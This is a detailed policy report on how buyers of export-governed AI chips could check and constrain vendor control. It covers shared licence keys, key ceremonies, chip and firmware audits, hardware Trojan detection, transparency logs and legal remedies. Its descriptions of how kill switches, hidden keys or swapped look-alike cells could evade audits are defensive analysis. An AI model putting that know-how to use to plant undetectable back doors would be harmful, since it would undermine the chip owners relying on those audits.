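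If the seven holders in the example were approvers, any one of them could veto a new rule, but the chips would stop only if four refused an extension. At the error rates in the table, the chance of a wrongful stop would be 0.27% for each extension, or about 3% over three years of quarterly extensions. With a bloc of three it would be about 34%. The cloud company's government might not be an approver, since the scheme favours states with bargaining power. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act as one collective approver.

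One option is to let a single approver extend the old rules, which would make a lockdown very unlikely. But an approver could then agree publicly to stricter rules and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres, whose chips could not detect that a new version existed. If a large majority were required instead, an approver that had learned to bypass the device on its own chips could refuse to sign and so disable everyone else's. As a partial remedy, approvers could keep their signing keys inside guarantee processors that number every signature, so that nobody could secretly approve two conflicting versions. The details are still a research question.

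Another option is to drop the veto and let, say, five of seven votes change the rules. Aarne and Petrie warn that a winning coalition could then slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival, perhaps to force that rival to share technology. They expect major states to demand enough votes to block changes, which they put at n − k when k of n votes are needed. The correct number is n − k + 1. With seven votes and a threshold of five, two refusals still leave five in favour, so blocking takes three.

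### The authors' safeguards against abuse

Petrie and colleagues concede that a worldwide system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse". Their main safeguard is to require several major states to approve every rule, which makes it hard for any one state to write rules for its own political ends. Aarne and Petrie add that states should restrict the system to real threats to international security, protect that limit in national law or even constitutions, and build enforcement only into specialised AI chips, never into personal devices.

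Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence could need a signature from only one of several major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. An issuing state might object because a smuggler would need only one lenient government, as the 52% for this arrangement in the first row of the table illustrates. For location checks, chips could contact landmark servers anonymously and accept answers from several states' servers, which would stop the operator of one server from singling out a customer by ignoring its chips.

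The most valuable safeguard for a buyer is a minimum of computing that nobody can take away, which Aarne and Petrie compare to a bill of rights. A chip whose rules or licence had lapsed would still work in a small cluster, or run particular programs that authorities had once approved as safe. Serving a known language model to bank customers might qualify. But nobody could force owners to fix errors in these guarantees later, so an unnoticed loophole would last as long as the chips. Aarne and Petrie consider this minimum too hard to build into early versions and hope to add it later, so the first buyers would go without it.

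### Status and time to build

No complete flexHEG device exists. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use in fine detail. They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies plan to build before 2030. In April 2026, Ansari rated hardware-enforced flexHEG licences as still needing research and development.

The engineering part of the report estimates that an enclosure that shows tampering would take 2–10 person-years, the guarantee processor 12–44, recording a chip's operations about 24, basic automatic checks 4, and sophisticated ones 10 or more. The total is roughly 40 to 90 person-years, within a budget of $10 million to $100 million. If the parts fit existing machines easily, deployment could follow in two to four years. If chip designers had to build them in, Petrie and Aarne estimate it would be 3.7 to 7.9 years before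 the new chips displaced older ones in frontier work.

The Institute for Progress essay *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* proposes a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to build a mature prototype that industry would then have to turn into a product. It argues that no company has the mix of skills, money and incentives to build the technology alone. If a government funded the programme in early 2027, the prototype would arrive around the start of 2030, too late for the cloud company to include it in this purchase.

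### Clipper's two escrow agencies

The United States tried splitting keys between custodians with the Clipper chip for encrypted telephones, announced in April 1993. Each chip had its own unit key, and two escrow agencies each held one share of it. To decrypt a recorded call, investigators sent both agencies the chip's serial number, combined the two shares they received into the unit key, and used it to recover the key for that call (Blaze, 2011, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*). Neither agency could unlock a call alone, but both belonged to the US executive branch, one in the Commerce Department and the other in the Treasury, so a foreign government would have had little reason to treat them as independent.

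Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, studied how the hardware made users comply, using a card with a related chip that the NSA had lent him. He found that a weak integrity check let users keep the strong encryption while giving investigators a useless access record. The two agencies could not have prevented this even by guarding their key shares perfectly, because the fault was in the chip's check. A licensed AI chip would have the same weakness if its signature check accepted false licences, however many governments shared the real key.

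The government kept the Clipper chip's cipher secret, so customers had to trust its quality. The NSA published the cipher in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper. Only AT&T produced a full product based on the system, a telephone device that cost over $1,000. The government agreed to buy a significant quantity in return for AT&T's cooperation.

### The key ceremonies of the domain-name root

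The internet's domain-name system is a more encouraging example. It translates names into network addresses, and since 2010 a signing key at its root has let computers check that the answers are genuine. ICANN, a California non-profit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two sites, in California and Virginia.

About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony at one of the sites to sign the working keys for the coming months. Each site has seven volunteer key holders from the technical community in various countries, and at least three must take part before staff can activate the device. Another seven people hold shares of the key that protects the backup, and five of them are needed to recover it. ICANN follows a published script, broadcasts the ceremony and releases the records, so outsiders can check what the device signed.

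The root's signatures expire, much like a chip licence. If nobody renewed them, computers that check signatures would start rejecting answers. To make a ceremony hard to block, the system therefore requires only three of a site's seven holders to attend. It has also coped with disruptions. In February 2020 a ceremony started days late because the lock on a safe had failed. That April, when the pandemic prevented travel, ICANN held a ceremony with few people on site and produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three.

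The seven chip-key holders could copy much of how the DNS root's keys are managed, including the public script and the practice of signing in advance when trouble is likely. Those arrangements protect mainly against dishonest insiders and accidents. They would reassure a buyer state much less about an order from the US government, because both sites are in the United States and ICANN is an American corporation.

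### Crypto AG

Placing a key holder in a neutral country would not guarantee the holder's independence. Crypto AG sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. In February 2020 the Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The agencies read customers' messages by having its engineers weaken the machines. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that Switzerland's own intelligence service had known of the foreign ownership since 1993.

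The customers set their own keys, but this did not protect them because the weakness was in the machines. The manufacturer's apparent neutrality also concealed who really owned it. The cloud company should therefore ask who funds, staffs and owns each of its seven key holders, including the Swiss university.

### A second key, pressure and deadlock

All the arrangements for sharing keys depend on the chip obeying only those keys. A designer could store a second public key in the chip's permanent memory, or leave in an undocumented test command, and the seven holders could sign honestly for years without noticing. Generating their key together before witnesses prevents anyone from keeping a secret copy of it, but only an inspection of finished chips could show whether they contain an extra key. In the flexHEG plan, the makers put the approvers' public keys into the guarantee processor during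 assembly, so the holders should watch that step. Someone who kept copies of the chips' own private keys could also forge their attestations.

The holders also have to be able to refuse a government's demands. An official of the International Criminal Court lost his Microsoft account because of American sanctions, and a university with US research grants or a bank that deals in dollars would have similar reasons to obey Washington. The protection therefore depends on how many holders one state can frighten, pay or order, rather than on how many countries they come from. Under the five-of-seven rule for renewals, a state that can influence three holders can stop the chips. A rival of the issuing state would be the holder least likely to give in, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) even suggests that a counterparty could sign licences. But the United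 States would worry that China, as a holder, might sign licences for smuggled chips, so the issuing state would find it hardest to accept the holder that best protects the buyer.

Signing can deadlock even when every key holder acts in good faith. Holders can go bankrupt, lose their keys, or need weeks to get a minister's approval. If an urgent security fix needs signatures from five of the seven holders, it must wait until the fifth signs. The parties could require fewer signatures for security fixes, but then a smaller group could also add a hidden function by labeling it a fix.

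If a key holder disappears, the others need a way to replace it. Petrie and Aarne allow an update to change who may approve later updates. If five of the seven holders could approve such a change, they could expel the other two, perhaps including the buyer state. If all seven had to agree, one lost key would make the list of holders permanent. Requiring six of the seven would allow for one lost key and let any two holders block an expulsion. But if a second key were lost before the first was replaced, the list could never change again. The remaining five holders would all have to sign every renewal, and the loss of a third key would stop the chips permanently once their licences ran out.

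## Checking the chip and its code independently

A second key hidden in the chip would defeat any arrangement for sharing control, so the buyer needs someone it trusts to inspect the chip. If the buyer state sends its own engineers to audit the cloud company's 10,000 chips, they have to read the design and the code, confirm that the chips run that code, compare the finished chips with the design, and review every later update. The vendor has reasons to withhold something at each step.

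| Step | What the auditors need | What the vendor is likely to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Read the design | Descriptions of all circuits, a list of stored keys and test commands | Most of the chip, including blocks licensed from other companies |
| Read the code | Source code of the start-up code, firmware and drivers | Firmware for security, power and memory |
| Match the code to the chip | Compilers, build settings, an unencrypted copy of each released file | Internal build tools, decryption keys |
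| Match the silicon to the design | The layout, chips to destroy, microscopes | The layout, and the factory's library of standard circuits |
| Repeat after every update | The changed source code before release | Early notice of unfixed security holes |

The vendor would also keep its signing keys, but the auditors can do all this work without them.

### Reading the design and the code

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in a language that resembles program code. Design software converts the description into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire for the factory to follow. The auditors would search the description for a second public key, an undocumented test command, or a path from memory to the network links that bypasses the normal controls. They could not study all 80 billion transistors of an H100 with equal care, even though many belong to copies of the same few circuits. They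 would probably concentrate on the start-up code, the key store, the test ports and the links to other devices, so they could miss a circuit hidden among the arithmetic units.

Even a willing vendor may not be allowed to show the design. US export rules treat disclosing controlled chip technology to a foreign national as an export, so NVIDIA might need a licence from BIS before letting the buyer state's engineers inspect it. The issuing state would then control who can check the chip for any back doors it had put there.

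The usual compromise is to let auditors read source code in a secure room without copying it, as at Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain and Kaspersky's transparency centres. The auditors should at least leave with a cryptographic fingerprint of every file they read, computed with their own tools. Otherwise they cannot tell later whether the product came from those files.

Suppose the firmware has a million lines and a careful reviewer reads 500 a day. One full reading takes 2,000 working days, or about nine person-years. An update that changes 1% of the lines takes another 20 days, if the vendor marks exactly what changed. Even careful readers may not recognise a deliberate weakness, because a missing check that lets an attacker take over the chip looks like an ordinary programming error. If the weakness is found, the vendor can apologise for it as a mistake and fix it.

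Petrie and Aarne note that security hardware spread throughout a chip is harder for the owner to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. They suggest confining the governance functions to dedicated blocks, so that the vendor can publish the design of those blocks and keep the rest secret. Auditors could then examine the whole governance feature, but they could not see a back door elsewhere on the chip.

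### How much is open already

In 2022 NVIDIA published the source code of its Linux kernel driver, and its Blackwell chips require this open version. But NVIDIA has moved much of the driver's former work into firmware that runs on a control processor inside the chip, and it distributes that firmware as signed machine code without the source. CUDA, the software layer that most AI programs for NVIDIA chips rely on, is also largely closed. AMD publishes more of its AI software but likewise ships most of its GPU firmware as machine code. For both companies' chips, the auditors can therefore read much of the code that sends instructions to the chip but little of the firmware that runs on it.

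Two open projects cover part of the gap. OpenTitan, which Google and several partners announced in 2019, is a complete design for a small security processor, including start-up code, encryption circuits, a random number generator and key storage. AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched Caliptra in 2022 as a block to build into larger chips. It holds the chip's identity key, takes the fingerprint of the firmware at start-up and signs the attestation. Ansari mentions both as candidates for the guarantee processor in flexHEG, whose designers want the whole device to be open.

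Neither project covers the arithmetic units, the memory controllers, the links between chips or the firmware that manages them. A chip with Caliptra could therefore give an accurate attestation of code that no outsider has read. The chip's maker also wires the open block to the rest of the chip and could leave a path that bypasses it. Auditors who want to rely on Caliptra need to see that wiring as well as the published design.

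### Does the chip run the code the auditors read?

A compiler translates source code into machine code. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools and settings gets an identical file. The auditors compile the source they have read, remove the signature from the vendor's released file, and compare the two files' fingerprints. If the vendor added even one instruction, the fingerprints will differ.

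Two builds of the same source code usually differ at first, for harmless reasons. The compiler may write the time of day or a folder name into the file, or process the parts in a different order each time. Developers have to find and remove these differences one by one. The Debian project has done this for the great majority of packages in its version of Linux, and the Tor Project releases reproducible builds of its browser so that users don't have to trust the people who compile it. No AI chip vendor is known to let outsiders reproduce its closed firmware.

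The compiler itself could add a back door to the code. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that does this whenever it compiles a login program, leaving no trace in the source code of the compiler or the program. The auditors can guard against this by rebuilding the compiler from source, starting with an unrelated compiler, and checking that the result is identical to the file the vendor uses. This requires the compiler's source code, and the vendor may have licensed the compiler from someone else.

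Next, the auditors have to show that the file they checked is the one on the chip. In attestation, the chip reports a fingerprint of its firmware, which NVIDIA's service normally checks against NVIDIA's list of expected values. With reproducible builds, the auditors could calculate those values themselves and run the comparison on the buyer state's server.

However, the chip's start-up circuits produce the fingerprint, and they could be designed to load one program and report the fingerprint of another. The auditors can check for this only by examining the silicon.

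### Comparing the silicon with the layout

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well microscope images reveal changes to a chip. Most digital circuits consist of standard cells, small ready-made units that each perform one logical operation, with empty filler cells in the gaps. A "red team" introduced ten changes in each of four chips. Of the ten, four were logic cells where the layout showed only filler, and six were logic cells of a different type from the one in the layout. A "blue team" had to find them.

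Because the researchers could not alter finished chips, Thorben Moos edited the design files instead, so that the unaltered chips no longer matched them in chosen places. Moos had designed the chips himself during his doctorate and had them manufactured, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*.

The blue team milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, then photographed it in thousands of tiles with a scanning electron microscope. The team's software fitted the tiles together, aligned them with the layout, cut out every cell and compared it with a reference image of the same cell type. The chips came from four manufacturing generations, which are named by their nominal feature size in nanometres.

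| Generation | Cells examined | Changes found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the finest chip. At a minute each, an analyst could check the 517 false alarms in less than nine hours. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and on the 28 nm chip one speck or hair could hide a whole row. The researchers expected cleaner rooms, better microscopes and machine learning to improve the results.

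The experiment did not cover every threat to a buyer state. Puschner and colleagues assumed an honest designer and a malicious factory or courier. If the vendor had put a kill switch into the layout, the chip would match the layout and pass the check. The images covered only the lowest layer, so they would not show changes made only to the wiring above it. The red team also chose its changes at random, whereas an attacker would look for cells that resemble each other.

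Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, looked for such pairs in the same images. They compared cells by their vias, tiny vertical contacts that show up as bright dots. If 12 of the 16 vias in two cells line up, the pair scores 0.75. To reduce noise, they averaged 50 examples of each cell type. In the 28 nm chip, five pairs with different functions scored 1. Most of the look-alikes had opposite functions, such as a cell that passes a signal on unchanged and one that inverts it.

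With the new method, the researchers found all 24 replaced cells from the original experiment, including the three the blue team had missed. False alarms from replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28 nm chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65 nm chip, where the software mistook bright flecks for vias.

They also designed an attack that this method cannot detect. They exchanged two cells in a 28 nm version of Ibex, an open processor core, so that the circuit that checks a program's permissions would always grant access. Ibex is the main processor in OpenTitan, so publishing a design does not by itself protect the chips built from it. The researchers did not manufacture the altered core, and a user would notice this change as soon as a program opened something it had no permission to open. A stealthier version would need a trigger and many more changed cells.

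The remedy adds little overhead if the vendor adopts it before manufacture. Leaving the nine look-alike cell types out of the 28 nm design increased its area by 0.013% and its power use by 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of those cells, but it would no longer resemble anything around it. A buyer with enough bargaining power could ask for this change in the vendor's next generation of chips.

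### The gap between laboratory samples and AI chips

AI chips are made with much finer processes than 28 nm. The H100 uses a 4 nm-class process with FinFET transistors, which rise from the surface as thin fins. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering and found that only four dealt with FinFET chips and none with the newer generation now entering production. They conclude that nobody can properly verify current chips. However, their evidence comes from published research, and they note that these methods are used in practice mainly for national security and supply-chain work. A large state may be able to do more than universities can.

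Dorschel and colleagues expect look-alike cells to become more common as features shrink. The average similarity between cells was about 0.35 to 0.37 in the three older generations and 0.5 at 28 nm. Averaging had removed most of the noise, so they attribute the increase to the cells themselves, and a sharper microscope would not reduce it. Their prediction for finer processes is based on a single 28 nm library.

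Chip size is a more immediate obstacle. The blue team needed 36 hours to photograph just under one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. An H100 measures 814 square millimetres, so at that speed one microscope would take about 30,000 hours, or three and a half years, to photograph the lowest layer alone. The H100's finer features would slow the work further, though industrial microscopes built for chips are faster. To recover the full circuit, the auditors would also have to remove and photograph every wiring layer. One slip can ruin a layer, so they would need several copies of the chip.

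X-rays can image all of a chip's layers without anyone having to strip them away. Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* describes a three-dimensional image of part of a commercial chip at a resolution of 4 nanometres, fine enough to show individual transistors. The researchers had to cut out a sample less than 5 micrometres wide, and Physics Today's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* (2024) reports that collecting the data took 40 hours. An upgraded X-ray source could in theory reduce this to one hour. Even at that speed, one instrument would need roughly 4,700 years to image an H100, which has the area of about 41 million such samples.

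Members of the same team, including Aidukas and Phillips, acknowledged in *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025) that high-resolution X-ray methods were too slow for inspecting chips on a large scale. They are working on faster scans that exploit the regular structure of chips. Smaller laboratory instruments are improving too. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) describes one that imaged a tiny region of a 130 nm chip in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 with the previous detector. Auditors could use such tools to examine a suspicious spot, such as the key store, but not to search a whole AI chip.

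### How many chips to open

Photographing a chip this way destroys it, so the auditors can check only a sample. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs (2024)* recommends combining destructive imaging with a "cut-and-choose" protocol, in which the inspecting side picks the chips to open and uses the rest. Because the supplier cannot know which chips will be picked, it risks discovery with every chip it alters.

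The calculation is the same as for inspectors looking for missing chips. If 1% of a cloud company's 10,000 chips are altered, opening 300 chosen at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The company would lose the 300 opened chips, which are 3% of its total and worth $9 million at $30,000 each. The table shows how the result changes when the attacker alters fewer chips.

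| Altered chips | Chance of finding one by opening 300 | Chips to open for a 95% chance | Value of those chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 300 | $9 million |
| 20 | 46% | About 1,400 | $42 million |
| 5 | 14% | About 4,500 | $135 million |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 | $285 million |

Five chips would be too few to shut down the data centre, but they might be enough to steal a ministry's encryption keys. The attacker would have to get those chips into the right servers, though. If the company mixes all its chips after delivery and gives the ministry 100 at random, the chance that at least one of the five ends up there is about 5%. Mixing the chips helps against hidden circuits that work on their own, but less against those that wait for a signal, because the attacker can hold off until it knows which chip went where.

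The calculation also assumes that the auditors recognise an altered chip when they see one. If they overlooked half of the altered chips at random, the chance of finding one in the first row would fall to about 78%. But they would miss a swap of two look-alike cells in every chip, so opening 3,000 chips instead of 300 would make no difference.

The auditors also could not photograph 300 H100s completely, because this would take one microscope about 1,000 years. If they suspect that the vendor or the factory altered every chip in the same way, they can photograph a different three-hundredth of the surface on each chip, so that the photographs together cover one complete chip. This would take one microscope three and a half years, or 42 microscopes a month. It would be a poor way to find five altered chips, because the auditors would have to open one of the five and also photograph the altered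 part of it.

Electrical tests don't damage chips, so they can be run on every one. According to *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale (2026)*, people screening for counterfeits already compare leakage currents and timing across large batches. A chip that differs from the rest of its batch is a good candidate for imaging under a microscope. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routinely using such tests alongside imaging, but warn that a Trojan with a rare enough trigger can pass them.

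These checks don't detect changes in software. Replaceable firmware is stored as data, so a chip with malicious firmware has the same transistors and wires as one without it. Auditors can in principle read start-up code from the images if the factory built it permanently into the circuits. A perfect match between silicon and layout shows that the hardware was unaltered when the chip left the factory, but it doesn't verify any other code.

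### Updates sent to one customer

Suppose the auditors have approved firmware version 12, and the vendor then signs a special version 13 just for the cloud company. The company's chips accept it because the signature is valid. Other customers receive the ordinary version 13, so nobody has a reason to compare the two.

Web browsers faced a similar problem. In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, and obtained a false certificate for Google that someone used to spy on people in Iran. The certificate was formally valid, and Google had no easy way to learn that it existed. Browser makers responded by requiring certificates to appear in public logs, where website owners can look for any they did not request.

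A log for firmware would work the same way. Before releasing an update, the vendor adds the update's fingerprint to a public list to which entries can only be added. The log's operator combines the fingerprints in pairs, combines the results in pairs again, and continues until a single fingerprint represents the whole list. Changing or deleting an old entry would change that final fingerprint. To prove that one file is among 1,000 in the log, the operator supplies only ten intermediate fingerprints, or 320 bytes. The cloud company's installation software checks this proof and refuses any update without one.

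The vendor could still send the company a secret version, but it would have to publish that version's fingerprint, and auditors elsewhere would ask why there were two versions 13. A dishonest log operator might show the company one list and everybody else another. The usual defence is to have independent witnesses, including some the buyer state trusts, sign the log's final value, so each customer can check that it sees the same list as the others. Google already keeps a public log of the system software for its Pixel phones.

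A log exposes a separate file made for particular customers, but the vendor could put harmful code in the file that everyone receives and have it run only on chips with certain serial numbers. Auditors have to read the source code to find that condition. The reproducible build ties the file to the source they read, and the log shows that all customers received that file. To avoid pointing attackers to unfixed security holes, the vendor could log the file's fingerprint at once, show auditors the source in confidence, and publish the source a month later.

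### Equipment that neither side trusts

Nuclear arms control has long faced this kind of distrust. Inspectors may want to confirm that a container holds a warhead before the host country dismantles it. A detailed radiation measurement would reveal secrets of the design, so specialists have developed "information barriers", detectors that make the measurement internally and display only a green or a red light. The host fears that the device will leak design secrets, and the inspectors fear that the host has rigged it to show green. Buyers and issuing states have much the same fears about a governed chip.

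One response is to design the device together. Russian, American and IAEA experts worked on such systems from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway later jointly developed an information barrier. A simple design helps because each side must understand every part. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University demonstrated a detector built around a 1970s processor. They reasoned that the processor's designers could not have planned a back door for warhead inspections decades later. The processor also has only a few thousand transistors, few enough for people to check.

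Choosing units at random guards against tampering with individual units. Suppose the two sides build ten identical detectors. The inspectors randomly pick one for the measurement and three others to take home and dismantle. The host keeps the detector used near the warhead, since it may have recorded secrets. If the host has rigged two of the ten, it succeeds only if the inspectors measure with a rigged detector (a 2 in 10 chance) and the three they dismantle are all sound (a 2 in 3 chance). Its overall chance is about 13%, and rigging any other number would lower it.

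The host also examines the detector for hidden transmitters and memory before it comes near the warhead. The inspectors test it on a known radioactive source before and after the measurement, and both sides seal it between uses. Governments have tried these procedures in exercises and demonstrations, but no treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm a warhead.

The method would suit a small security block or a meter that both governments could design together, but not a whole AI processor, which is far too complex and too valuable to its vendor. Random selection would be easier to apply to AI processors. If the cloud company picked its chips at random from the vendor's general stock instead of accepting crates packed for it, anyone trying to supply it with altered chips would have to alter many that went to other customers, any of whom might notice. Ansari argues that nobody can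 make a chip that a determined state cannot tamper with, so governance hardware should meet a standard similar to that of nuclear verification, in which tampering leaves evidence.

An arms-control detector works for a few hours without updates, but the cloud company's chips would run for perhaps five years. At four security fixes a year, they would receive about 20 updates, any of which could undo what the auditors approved. If the buyer state has money for only one permanent team, it should employ code reviewers and have chips opened only when a new chip model arrives.

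## Binding the vendor and its government by law and contract

Auditors can check what the cloud company's chips do today, but not whether the vendor will keep sending trustworthy updates next year, because people at the vendor and in Washington have yet to decide that. Buyers usually try to constrain such decisions with a legal promise. If someone breaks the promise by disabling a chip, the buyer can seek damages, though the promise cannot restart the chip. The promise's strength depends on who can break it, who could sue, in which court and for how much.

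### The vendor's word

A public statement, such as NVIDIA's in 2025 that its chips have no kill switches, is the weakest promise because the company can drop it whenever its policy changes. Fleet Intelligence went from optional to compulsory for foreign neoclouds in under a year. A customer who objected would probably have had no legal claim, since announcing that software is optional does not contractually bind a company to keep it that way.

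If the statement was already false when the cloud company bought its chips, the company could sue for misrepresentation and ask for its money back. Sales contracts often make this difficult by providing that the written terms replace anything the seller said earlier. The company may also have no contract with NVIDIA because it bought its servers from a distributor. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, and shareholders can sue over statements that misled investors, but neither route is designed to compensate a foreign customer.

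### A contract with the chip designer

The cloud company therefore needs a commitment signed by NVIDIA itself. Suppose NVIDIA warrants that nobody can disable the chips remotely, in a contract governed by New York law, as many international contracts are. Under New York's sales law, a buyer normally has four years from delivery to sue over a broken warranty, even if the defect was hidden. If someone used a kill switch in the fifth year, it would be too late to sue. The buyer can avoid this by having the warranty expressly cover the chips' future performance for as long as the buyer plans to run them.

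NVIDIA could choose to break the contract and pay damages. The liability cap would limit those damages, and many vendors set it at the previous year's fees. At a rent of $2 an hour and 40% utilisation, each of the 10,000 chips earns $19.20 a day, or about $70 million a year for the whole data centre. If all the chips stopped for six months, the data centre's operator would lose about $35 million in rent. With a cap of $10 million, it would recover less than a third of that.

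NVIDIA could also break the contract on US government orders, and then it might owe nothing. New York's sales law excuses late or missing deliveries when the seller complied in good faith with a government order, even if the order later proves invalid. A US court would also not order a company to break US export law. But New York's sales law lets a seller accept a heavier obligation, so the contract can require NVIDIA to pay whenever the chips stop working, whoever gave the order. NVIDIA would either charge for taking on that risk or refuse to accept it.

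The parties can choose arbitration instead of a national court. The New York Convention, a 1958 treaty, obliges more than 170 countries to enforce awards by foreign arbitrators, so a buyer that won an arbitration in Singapore could pursue NVIDIA's assets in many of them. An arbitrator can award money or order NVIDIA to sign a firmware update, but if US law forbids signing it, the buyer will probably get only money.

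### Orders a US company has to obey

Updates and technical support can themselves count as exports. US regulations cover American software and technology wherever they are, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by writing to a single company. In May 2025 it sent such letters to suppliers of chip-design software, and Synopsys, one of the largest, stopped sales and services in China. The department lifted the restriction about five weeks later. When the US put the Chinese phone maker Huawei on its export blacklist in 2019, suppliers needed temporary permission to keep sending updates to phones already in use, and that permission ended in August 2020.

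NVIDIA has little power to prevent such orders, even when they hurt it. In 2025 the government extended its controls to the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed for China within the earlier limits, and the company wrote off $5.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. The Commerce Department can block or allow exports of advanced chips without consulting Congress, according to The Standard. Anyone who wilfully violates export control law faces up to 20 years in prison, so no executive will sign an update to honour a customer's contract if an order forbids it.

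Published software is the main exception, because US export controls generally do not cover code that anyone may download. Each driver the vendor publishes therefore gives the buyer a lasting benefit. Publishing helps less with firmware, which still needs the vendor's signature.

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data they possess or control, wherever they store it, when prosecutors have a valid warrant or other order. NVIDIA's monitoring service may fall under this law because it stores customers' telemetry. Even if it doesn't, prosecutors can subpoena a company's ordinary business records. Intelligence agencies have separate powers under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which they usually use in secret. A court can also forbid a provider to tell its customer about an order.

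These orders cannot reach data that the vendor does not hold. A contract clause that limits what data the chip sends, and requires the vendor to delete that data after a few weeks, therefore protects a buyer better than a promise to resist requests.

It is unclear whether a court could make a vendor sign malicious firmware. In February 2016 a US magistrate judge ordered Apple to write and sign iPhone software that would let the FBI guess the passcode of a dead attacker's phone. Apple refused and challenged the order. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the case the next month, so no higher court settled the question. NVIDIA therefore could not truthfully promise a buyer that a court would let it refuse such an order.

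### Microsoft's promises to European governments

Microsoft made the most developed promises of this kind in April 2025, when Europeans were worrying about their dependence on American cloud services. It promised to contest any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, in court if necessary, and to write this commitment into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It also said it would store backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the legal right to use them if a court forced it to suspend services. A board of European nationals would oversee its European data centres.

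The first promise obliges Microsoft to challenge a suspension order in court, but Microsoft can still lose. The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless a judge halts it. If the judge declines, the customer will lose service, and will get no damages because Microsoft will have kept its promise. The promise also covers only governments and the Commission, so a bank or a private cloud company would need its own contract. It would not cover the International Criminal Court either, because the court is not a national government.

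Still, the promise to fight has some value. In 2013 Microsoft refused to comply with a US warrant for emails stored in Dublin, and it won in a federal appeals court in 2016. In 2018, while the Supreme Court was considering the case, Congress settled the question in the government's favor by passing the CLOUD Act. By then, Microsoft's refusal had kept the customer's emails from the government for more than four years.

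The code in Switzerland protects against a longer interruption, because a European partner that already runs data centres could use it to keep the software working after Microsoft withdrew. However, the promise covers suspensions that a court requires, whereas sanctions and export orders take effect without a court. American code also stays subject to US export regulations even in Zurich, so a new order could forbid the partner to use it, and the partner would risk being blacklisted if it did.

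For AI chips the arrangement would be weaker. A partner with Microsoft's source code can compile it and run it on its own servers, but NVIDIA's chips will reject firmware that a partner compiles from NVIDIA's source unless it is signed with NVIDIA's key. A Swiss repository for chips would have to contain updates that NVIDIA had already signed, or a second signing key that NVIDIA had set the chips to accept before selling them.

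In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, under oath. Senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to US authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, and added that it had never happened. Any American chip vendor holding telemetry about a ministry's chips would have to give much the same answer. Under US law, a vendor could truthfully offer an unconditional guarantee only if it had arranged not to hold the data.

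### Rules from the Commerce Department

Only the US government can promise to withhold its own orders. The quickest way is by regulation. For example, a regulation could permanently permit security updates for any governed chip that passes its location checks. NVIDIA could then ship updates without asking for permission, and a buyer would know the policy in advance.

The department could break this promise by publishing a new rule. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into tiers for AI chip exports. In May, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would be rescinded. Individual export licences are no more secure, because the department may suspend or revoke them without notice.

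A buyer would have little chance in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US export statute, exempts the department's decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which people normally challenge federal rules. The buyer might still argue that officials had exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. If the buyer won, the court could cancel the new rule but would not award compensation for the months the chips stood idle.

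Regulation can also impose the limits that buyers fear. In March 2026 the Commerce Department was drafting a rule under which a buyer of fewer than 1,000 chips might avoid needing a licence only if the manufacturer monitored their use and prevented them from working together in a cluster, according to Gamereactor's *U.S legislation to force foreign investment when purchasing AI chips*, which relays a Reuters report. Buyers of 200,000 or more would have to admit export control officers to their sites and either invest in the United States or give security guarantees. The draft was not final, but officials were considering a limit on how exported chips function that would not need a new law from Congress.

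### The Chip Security Act, from 2025 to 2026

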